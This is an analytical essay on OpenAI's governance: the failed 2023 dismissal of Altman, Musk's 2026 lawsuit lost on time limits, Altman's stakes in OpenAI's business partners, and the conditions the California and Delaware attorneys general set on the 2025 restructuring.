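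Brockman resigned within hours. Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and on Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to follow them. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

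Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned, and Sutskever also left the board. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft, which previously had no seat, gained a non-voting observer seat. It gave up that seat in July 2024 after antitrust regulators began to investigate, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court (2025) in Musk's case.

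### Why the dismissal did not last

One explanation, in line with the argument about superstakeholders, is that people with equity and computing power could defeat any decision the board made, however carefully it had prepared. Toner and McCauley made a similar argument in a 2024 article in The Economist, quoted by TIME, which says that self-regulation by AI companies will prove unenforceable under the pressure of profit and that governments must play an active part.

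The other explanation is that the board failed through its own mistakes. It removed a popular chief executive, told his staff almost nothing about why, and had not won over Microsoft or the managers it needed to keep the company running. Employees of an ordinary corporation might have revolted too. If this explanation is right, nonprofit control could still work with a better-prepared board.

An outside review gives some support to the second explanation. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the upheaval that followed. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust,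 not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who received it owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. The finding about safety is also hard to reconcile with Toner's complaint about safety processes, though they could both be accurate if the directors were more concerned about the lack of candour than about the safety processes themselves. More importantly, the review does not settle which of the two explanations is right, because it examined how the board made its decision, and the explanations differ on what would have happened if the board had made the same decision well.

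Better evidence on that question could exist. If employees with little or no equity signed the letter as readily as those about to sell shares, money mattered less than the first explanation implies. Messages among Microsoft and the other investors that weekend might show whether they would have accepted a dismissal backed by detailed reasons. Pollsters at the time did not ask people why they thought the board had failed, so their results don't help answer the question.

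The explanations are also compatible. By saying so little, the board left itself without allies, which it needed because employees held equity and Microsoft supplied the servers. A board with a well-documented case might have kept more of the staff on its side. It would still have needed many of them to agree, so its control would have been weaker than OpenAI's documents described.

The episode is also an imperfect test of whether a nonprofit board can stop a dangerous model, which is what the public most needs from it. Employees might accept a delayed release more easily than the loss of their chief executive, because a delay would threaten their shares less. But directors who remember 2023 may hesitate to order a delay if Altman objects.

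TIME reports that on the weekend of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. His answer was reassuring for people worried about losing money in a boardroom dispute, but less so for those who want directors to be able to remove a chief executive they no longer believe.

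### What Musk asked the court to decide

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then withdrew that case and sued in federal court in August. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the federal case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. She found the founders' early emails "highly suggestive", but other evidence implied that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself. She also thought the public interest was strong enough to justify an early trial on part of the case.

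That trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and covered three of Musk's dozens of claims. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, which means using money given for a particular charitable purpose for something else, and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He accused Microsoft of knowingly helping them breach the trust.

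Musk donated much less to OpenAI than the sums in dispute. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that he had not given anywhere near $1 billion, Musk answered that "in strict monetary terms" he had contributed $38 million (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*).

Musk changed the remedies he sought shortly before the trial. According to a filing by OpenAI (2026), in January he sought only a payment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI's nonprofit to himself. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya) reports that by the trial he wanted more than $130 billion paid to the nonprofit instead. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to undo the restructuring. The new demands suit a case about a charity much better, since a charity that has lost its assets ought to get them back. But the late change made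 it easier for OpenAI to argue that Musk was not suing on the charity's behalf.

OpenAI mainly argued that Musk's gifts had not come with a commitment to stay a nonprofit. Its lawyers said that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm to compete with Google and had left after failing to gain control of it. In early 2018 he proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The lawyers also pointed out that a nonprofit board still controlled the business.

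The defence was strong against Musk because he had wanted to make the same change himself. It is a weaker answer to anyone else who relied on OpenAI's assurances. The company had told the public for years that its structure put the mission before investors' returns. It could have kept every promise to Musk and still disappointed people who had never donated to it.

### What the witnesses said

More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and the lawyers spent much of that time on whether Altman and Musk were honest. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced a decisive document. It quoted the judge as saying the case came down to whom the jurors would believe.

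UNB reports that Toner and McCauley testified about their concerns over Altman's truthfulness. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said he told one person one thing and the next person the opposite, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman if he was completely trustworthy, Altman hesitated and then replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

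This testimony makes the board's reason for dismissing Altman more credible than it seemed in 2023. Murati was not a director, but her account resembles the directors' complaint. The testimony does not show that dismissal was the right response, and it does not affect WilmerHale's criticisms of the process. Toner and McCauley also have an interest in justifying a decision that led to the loss of their board seats.

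The law professors who testified for the two sides disagreed sharply about OpenAI's for-profit arm. CBS News reports that Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard saw no issues with the for-profit entity, which OpenAI formed in partnership with Microsoft. Coates said it had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That figure is plausible, since 26% of a company worth $852 billion is about $222 billion.

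OpenAI's nonprofit, however, was set up to steer the development of AI. The size of its shareholding does not show whether it can still do that, or whether it received a fair price for its claim on returns above the profit caps.

David Schizer, testifying for Musk's side, said that people who work for nonprofits customarily accept lower pay because they care about the mission. OpenAI's founders had decided that they could not hire the best researchers on those terms. Sutskever testified that they also sought investors because progress in AI needs "a big computer", and that they began discussing a for-profit when they considered how to pay for one (The Ringer, 2026). His account supports OpenAI's claim that it needed capital, and it is more persuasive because he had voted to dismiss Altman and has since left the company.

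Sworn testimony is good evidence of particular facts, such as who attended a meeting or how much someone owns, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and the other side's lawyers can confront them with their own emails. It is less reliable on motives and on events from many years ago. In his closing argument, Savitt said that witnesses had answered between 150 and 200 times that they could not remember, and that nearly all of these answers came from Musk's side. That count came from a lawyer arguing one side of the case, but memories of conversations in 2017 are bound to be poor.

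The rivalry between Musk and OpenAI also shaped what evidence became public. Musk owns a competing AI company, and in 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets. According to The Ringer, he contacted OpenAI's founders about a settlement two days before the trial, and when Brockman refused, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for embarrassing evidence about Altman, as OpenAI's lawyers did about Musk.

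Neither side in the 2026 trial had much to gain from asking how OpenAI's board handles a model it considers unsafe. The judge also restricted testimony about the dangers of AI. She did not allow Stuart Russell, an AI safety researcher, to say "extinction" in front of the jury because she thought it would be prejudicial. As a result, the trial produced a detailed record of promises, money and quarrels, but little evidence on whether OpenAI's structure had made its models safer.

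### Stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

The most useful new facts for outsiders were about conflicts of interest. On 12 May Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that these holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The largest, at about $1.7 billion, was in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. Altman also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing. His stake in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was only $3.2 million.

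Altman could gain from OpenAI's commercial decisions even though he has no direct equity in the company, as the list shows. Hansmann's theory relies on a ban on distributing profits, but that ban doesn't stop a nonprofit or its subsidiary from buying from a company that a director owns, which benefits the director.

Altman answered that he had recused himself, or stepped aside, from decisions in which he had an interest. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024, Helion agreed to secure future energy for OpenAI. Altman said he was recused on both sides of that agreement and did not sign it. He told the court that recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire (2026).

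Altman therefore stepped aside only at the end of the process, by which point a chief executive who has proposed a supplier and recommended it to the board has already influenced the outcome. He chaired Helion's board until March 2026 and acknowledged that securing energy and computing power takes up a large share of his time at OpenAI.

As Altman pointed out, OpenAI has never bought power from Helion, so it may have lost nothing so far. But Helion has no revenue, and an agreement with a famous customer could still make its shares more valuable.

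He took a more direct part in OpenAI's 2024 deal to use Reddit's data. GeekWire puts the deal at $200 million. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public earlier that year, though he had sold them by the end of 2025. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Most people would not describe someone who helps negotiate a deal as recused from it, although board approval is a real safeguard.

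For recusal to protect the organisation, the remaining decision-makers must also be independent. Brockman holds stakes in companies backed by Altman's family fund, according to Analytics Drift's account of a letter that a congressional committee sent during the trial. His journal, which Musk's lawyers used as evidence, included notes on how he might make $1 billion. He has since made about $30 billion, according to the Mendocino Voice.

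None of this proves that OpenAI overpaid anyone or chose a worse supplier. Proving that would require comparing the terms with other offers and reading the minutes of the meetings where directors discussed them. Still, the disclosures give outsiders a reason to ask for those records. They also show how much OpenAI's structure had let it keep private, since the full list became public only through a lawsuit.

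### What the jury and the judge decided

On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They had deliberated for less than two hours. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the claim for breach of charitable trust.

International Business Times gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. The first two dates are three and two years before Musk filed his federal suit, and the third is three years before he added Microsoft to it. Musk testified that he came to see what was happening in three phases, the last starting around 2022. But the jurors found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021, according to Gold and Delouya. The Ringer mentions old tweets, emails and term sheets that suggested he had held the same complaint for years.

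The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched anyone, because the verdict form began with the time limits. Both sides had agreed to the form in advance. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis of the case, notes that jurors who found a claim too late had to skip the remaining questions about it. The jury also did not decide whether Altman promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, although the judge had said in January that a jury must decide this, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

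The verdict was also only advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the jury's finding immediately, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and confirmed her decision in a written order on 20 May. She did not rule on the merits, so neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI wronged a charity.

The jurors' answers do not support some accounts of the verdict. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that the jury had cleared OpenAI and its executives of breaching the trust. Savitt said the finding confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that only the date was in question.

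Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He could not do so at once, because a party can usually appeal only when the whole case is over, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims from the trial. According to Mondaq's analysis, written after 10 August, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. There appear to be no reports of one since. The Ninth Circuit appeal that made headlines in July is from a separate trade-secret case brought by Musk's company xAI (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

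If Musk appeals, he will probably struggle. The judge suggested that the time limit was a question of fact, according to Tom's Hardware, and appeals courts are reluctant to reopen such questions. The advisory jury adds some uncertainty. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says that such a jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals court would then have to look at the judge's own findings. Even if Musk won the appeal, the case would probably only go back for a decision on the questions that the jurors skipped.

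A settlement could also end the matter without an answer. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator to help the parties resolve every claim that had not reached final judgment (MLex, 2026), which includes the charitable-trust claim.

Two law scholars conclude in the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofits' obligations. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over several years. A donor who sued at the first stage might have had little harm to point to, and one who waited for clearer evidence could run out of time. Time limits protect defendants from stale evidence and opportunistic claims, but when a donor sues too late over a charity's assets, the public may also lose, even though it had no right to sue. The limit that defeated Musk depended on what he knew and when,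 so the verdict does not prevent an attorney general from bringing a case on the public's behalf.

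## How two attorneys general judged OpenAI's restructuring

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's, could have sued over OpenAI's restructuring. Both investigated for more than a year, but they negotiated with OpenAI instead of suing, and in October 2025 they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. Those conditions show how far regulators with access to OpenAI's documents were willing to rely on the company.

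### Why both states had a say

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people it exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice describes those people as "all of humanity". Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to restructure.

California claimed authority because it supervises out-of-state charities that operate there. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) also cited court decisions that let California's attorney general protect a charity's assets when the charity has little contact with the state where it is incorporated, as is the case with OpenAI. OpenAI cooperated with the attorney general's office rather than contesting its authority.

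Bonta's investigation lasted a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). During that time, the office also refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, a decision that OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) cites.

### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI (2024) gave the cost of AI as the main reason for its original plan. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By late 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and investors willing to back OpenAI on that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

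Under the plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, a restriction it had presented as a safeguard in 2019.

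OpenAI's announced plan was to make its mission the PBC's stated public benefit, though Not For Private Gain, the group of critics, later wrote that OpenAI had not made this commitment. The commitment offered little protection, because a PBC's directors need only balance the stated benefit against other interests, and the nonprofit would have had no more power over them than any other minority shareholder.

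Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the restructuring. He worried that a rich charity alongside the public benefit corporation would give the corporation too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

### The objections

In April 2025 an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) asked both attorneys general to stop the plan. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Luigi Zingales, Hart's co-author on amoral drift, also signed.

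Their argument starts from OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. OpenAI could pursue that purpose by building AGI itself or by helping somebody else build it safely. It therefore could not justify the plan just by showing that it would raise more money or stay ahead of competitors. It had to show that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first, and the signatories thought OpenAI differed from its competitors because of the nonprofit control it wanted to give up.

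They also argued that no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because money could no longer buy comparable influence over AI. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work. As they read the plan, the nonprofit would receive nothing for control, since the new shares would only replace its existing financial interest.

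The letter cited Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission. He had pointed to nonprofit control, the profit caps, a mostly independent board and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn these safeguards into obstacles.

The more than 50 organisations that backed the petition had much less faith in the nonprofit's board. They argued that OpenAI's move of its staff, research and computing resources into a for-profit arm in 2019 was acceptable only because the nonprofit clearly controlled that arm. They said the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 had shown that it did not. They also cited a 1977 California case about a hospital corporation that wanted to use its assets for medical clinics. The court refused because the new use had to match the organisation's purposes, whether or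 not it was desirable.

The petitioners therefore wanted Bonta to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. California had done something similar in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became businesses. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* gives the example of Blue Cross of California, which eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

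Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been writing to Bonta since January 2024. It called the nonprofit a "rubber stamp" and wanted the attorneys general to dissolve it. Its September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* added that a nonprofit that both controlled the company and was its largest shareholder would shield the company from other shareholders and the public. If the nonprofit was following the company's wishes, the company would answer to almost nobody.

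As evidence, Public Citizen said that OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that AI regulation was essential, but by 2025 was asking the federal government to override state AI laws. A charity could sincerely prefer one national standard, so this is weaker evidence than the events of 2023. The request is still hard to reconcile with the mission if, as Public Citizen says, OpenAI wanted the industry largely to regulate itself.

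These critics all opposed the December plan but disagreed about the remedy. Not For Private Gain called for preserving the board's control, adding staff and information, and removing any director who had undermined the board's integrity. The petitioners and Public Citizen thought the board had already failed. An attorney general who agreed with them would have little reason to preserve nonprofit control instead of giving the assets away.

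### The reversal and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control, and credited the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office described the same talks as "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. After the deal closed, Not For Private Gain thanked both officials, as well as the petition's supporters and the former employees who had spoken out.

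Each party's account makes that party look good. The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they could take OpenAI to court on the public's behalf. Musk's lawsuit may have contributed too, since the judge had offered an early trial two months before. The campaigners, who could not force OpenAI to do anything, gave the officials legal arguments and made it harder for them to approve the plan quietly.

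The May plan still removed the profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI developer looked likely to dominate, but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies". But a cap costs investors money only if their returns are enormous, and if Altman was right about competition, such returns were less likely and investors had less to lose by keeping the cap. Their insistence on removing it suggests either that they still hoped for very large returns or that they disliked unfamiliar terms, which was OpenAI's other explanation.

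Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition in a letter to Bonta. They said the nonprofit had received fair value, set by an independent valuation, for what it transferred in 2019. They also said its charitable assets were now mainly its stakes in the business, which nobody had diverted. Giving employees equity served the mission, they argued, because OpenAI could not otherwise hire the people it needed. The lawyers compared OpenAI with Mozilla, whose charitable foundation controls a for-profit subsidiary that does business with Google. But Mozilla's foundation owns that subsidiary outright, so the subsidiary has no outside investors pressing for higher returns.

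To explain why it needed capital, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, had taken more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure.

The lawyers also said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. This was correct when the lawyers wrote, because OpenAI had changed its plan after the petitioners made the claim on 9 April. The petitioners had accurately described the December plan, under which the PBC would "run and control" the business.

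The new plan did not satisfy Not For Private Gain either. In a second letter that May, the group objected, like Dorff and Whitmer, that the PBC's directors could put profit first. It pointed out that the existing business's operating agreement put the mission first. The attorneys general later secured part of what the group wanted.

### OpenAI's own commission

While the attorneys general were reviewing the plan, OpenAI asked a five-member commission to advise its nonprofit. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, convened the commission, and its members included Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) reported in July, after consulting more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months. These included Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose staff had helped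 to organise the Not For Private Gain letter.

Most of the recommendations concern how the nonprofit should give away money. On governance, the commissioners described OpenAI as the only major AI organisation structurally accountable to the two attorneys general and called this accountability a strength. They wanted the nonprofit's directors to put the mission first, and they asked for strong conflict-of-interest rules, regular public reports and a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets. In their governance chapter, they called for "insulation from for-profit interference" but did not say whether the nonprofit's directors could also sit on the company's board, which was the most disputed question about the nonprofit's independence.

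The commissioners told OpenAI's board, "we trust the commitment to your mission runs deep". They based this on the time they had spent with OpenAI's staff, especially its researchers. They acknowledged in the report that some of the communities they consulted were sceptical of the whole exercise.

According to Newsday, OpenAI chose the commissioners and asked them mainly about philanthropy, and their advice was not binding. OpenAI called the findings independent, and the commissioners said they had started every consultation themselves, but their confidence in the company is still weak evidence that the public shared it. Their support for outside enforcement deserves more weight, because even a friendly panel did not want to rely on OpenAI's good intentions alone.

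### What the attorneys general required

California's memorandum of understanding (MOU), dated 27 October 2025, has 28 numbered clauses. Some of them record what OpenAI had already offered. In a letter in May, OpenAI had promised the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, a power to remove them, and a veto over changing the mission or selling the company, but it also said those directors would balance the mission against other interests. The letter did not include the special rule for safety decisions, the safety committee's powers, or the requirement for directors who serve only the nonprofit. The attorneys general probably won these in the negotiations, although OpenAI had said in May that some details were still undecided.

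#### Control of the board

The MOU calls only the nonprofit's power to appoint directors "sole", which is consistent with shareholders having the power to remove them. The nonprofit must approve any new class of shares with a vote on directors, so the PBC cannot dilute the nonprofit's appointment power on its own. The nonprofit's board may give up the nonprofit's special shares, and the attorney general cannot veto that decision.

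#### Safety decisions

On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group, the PBC, may consider only the mission. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost $1 billion in revenue. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the danger of releasing the model. OpenAI Group's directors cannot count it as a loss to shareholders, but they could still argue that the company needs the money to pursue its mission. The rule's effect therefore depends partly on how honestly they apply it.

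The MOU keeps the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. It could therefore still stop a release if the company loosened those limits under pressure.

Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair cannot be a director of the PBC but may attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive. The MOU does not bar the committee's other members from being PBC directors.

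#### Separate directors

Within a year, at least one director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The other directors may serve on both boards if they take annual training on their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, so the company helps teach the nonprofit's directors when to put the company's interests aside.

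#### Meetings, notice and experts

Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and the PBC's senior managers must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in who controls the PBC, a change to its mission, a material weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to examine any of these, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs.

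Notice gives the attorney general three weeks to assess a change and, if necessary, ask a court to block it, but no power to veto it. The list of changes that require notice includes an office move but not the release of an AI model, so the attorney general would have to learn about a risky release at a regular meeting, from the press or by asking.

The headquarters clause also reflects California's economic interest, which has little to do with charity. The MOU mentions the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and Bonta's statement listed the promise to stay there alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. Californians and "all of humanity" do not always want the same things from OpenAI, and an official who wants a large employer to stay has some reason not to push it too hard. There is no sign that this changed the outcome.

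### Delaware's review

Jennings's office aimed to put safety ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and ensure the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. The office's conditions closely match California's. For example, the nonprofit can use the PBC's models, research and staff, and under the California version it does not have to pay for them.

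Delaware also hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Outside advice mattered because OpenAI's directors were approving an exchange between a charity they ran and a company most of them would also direct. In its MOU, the California Attorney General relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Delaware's own adviser could test that claim. But the announcement gives none of Moelis's figures, so the public has to trust the attorney general's judgement of the price.

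### What kind of trust this was

California's attorney general was "expressly and solely relying" on information and representations that OpenAI had said were accurate. This wording protects the attorney general, because the promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts and nothing important has changed. A false or incomplete answer would give the office grounds to reopen the matter.

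Neither attorney general seems to have had much trust in OpenAI on safety. On 5 September 2025, seven weeks before the agreement, they wrote to the company about a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that had followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Public Citizen quotes them saying that OpenAI and its industry "are not where they need to be" on safety. The MOU commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

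The two attorneys general still relied on OpenAI, but they kept ways to check on it and to go to court. OpenAI has accepted the San Francisco court's authority over disputes about the MOU, and it cannot end the agreement without the California attorney general's consent. These terms give outsiders a much better reason for confidence than a voluntary promise, which a company can withdraw on its own.

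The main weakness is that the regulators depend on OpenAI for information. A right to reopen the matter is useful only if somebody discovers that the company's information was wrong. The MOU doesn't set fines or other fixed penalties, so the attorney general would have to persuade a court to order a remedy. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the MOU for the nonprofit, which shows how close the charity and the business are.

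### Was the result better than what it replaced?

Not For Private Gain compared the final structure with the one before it and with the December 2024 plan. The table condenses its comparison.

| Feature | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit control | Managed the business | None | Approves safety decisions, appoints directors and can remove them |
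| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | None | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| Mostly independent board | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and help a safer project | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all returns above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
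| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | Health, and making society more resilient to AI |

The result looks good compared with the December plan but much worse compared with the 2019 structure. Most of what the attorneys general secured had belonged to the nonprofit before OpenAI proposed to take it away, so considering only the last year of argument can make the public's gains seem larger than they were. A company that expects to negotiate also has reason to start by asking for more than it needs, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did so deliberately.

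Oversight by the attorneys general is the hardest item to score. They now have less authority over the business because the nonprofit has less. But before 2025 they were allowed, not required, to question OpenAI. Now they have regular meetings with the company and specific promises to enforce. Not For Private Gain suggests this might lead to more oversight in practice.

The OpenAI Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help. Delaware's officials considered the Charter one of their main concessions, but OpenAI did not put this promise in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a competitor was safe enough to help.

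### What the nonprofit received for the profit cap

In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of OpenAI's board valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. The stake was 26%, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Press reports in January 2025 had suggested a stake of about $30 billion. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but the nonprofit's percentage also rose, which suggests that somebody bargained on its behalf.

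Whether 26% was a fair exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Under the 2023 terms described at Musk's trial, the nonprofit would have received $6.08 billion of the first $275 billion and everything after that. If total payouts are X billion dollars, the two arrangements are equal when

6.08 + (X − 275) = 0.26X

which gives X ≈ 363. If OpenAI paid out less than about $363 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would do better with 26%. If it paid out more, the old terms would be better. At $1 trillion, for instance, the nonprofit would get $260 billion under the new arrangement and about $731 billion under the old one.

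This calculation leaves out several factors that favour the new arrangement. The old caps rose every year, and if they had doubled before OpenAI paid anything, the break-even point would have been about $727 billion. Investors who arrived after 2023 also had claims. The 26% share benefits the nonprofit from the start, whereas it might have waited decades for the residual. But new share issues can dilute that stake. The exchange left the nonprofit richer in most ordinary scenarios, though not in the extreme ones OpenAI had in mind when it created the cap, where it would be poorer.

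Public Citizen proposed a different test, arguing that OpenAI owed the nonprofit at least the difference between $500 billion and what the company would be worth with the cap still in place. If the capped company were worth $350 billion, the payment would be at least $150 billion. This would be right if removing the cap only moved money from the charity to investors. But some of the increase in value may have come from new investment that the cap had kept away, and the nonprofit never owned that part.

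The warrant could restore some of what the nonprofit gave up in cases where OpenAI becomes hugely profitable. Its target is a tenfold rise in the PBC's share price within 15 years, which would require an average gain of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would then receive. Not For Private Gain worries that the deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public, which could influence its safety committee. The old structure had no deadline, but it had a similar problem because the nonprofit collected its residual only if OpenAI became hugely profitable.

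### How real is the nonprofit's control?

The most common criticism is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so in 2023 and failed, which supports Weissman's conclusion. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, part of a coalition that had grown to more than 60 organisations, told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

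OpenAI wanted the overlap to avoid fragmented governance, according to Neowin. Directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, while a separate board could easily end up arguing about decisions already made. But the power to appoint directors is a check only if the people who hold it might choose someone else, and the nonprofit's directors are mostly judging themselves when they assess the company's board. Two directors who serve only the nonprofit can raise objections and insist on records, but they cannot outvote the others.

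Critics also complain that the safety committee's powers are poorly defined. The MOU refers to a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published, and to the committee's practice before the restructuring, which outsiders cannot see either. However, Bonta's office must receive the contract that sets out the approval right, and the power to halt a release is stated clearly. It is less clear what else counts as a safety decision. For example, Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may conflict with its mission.

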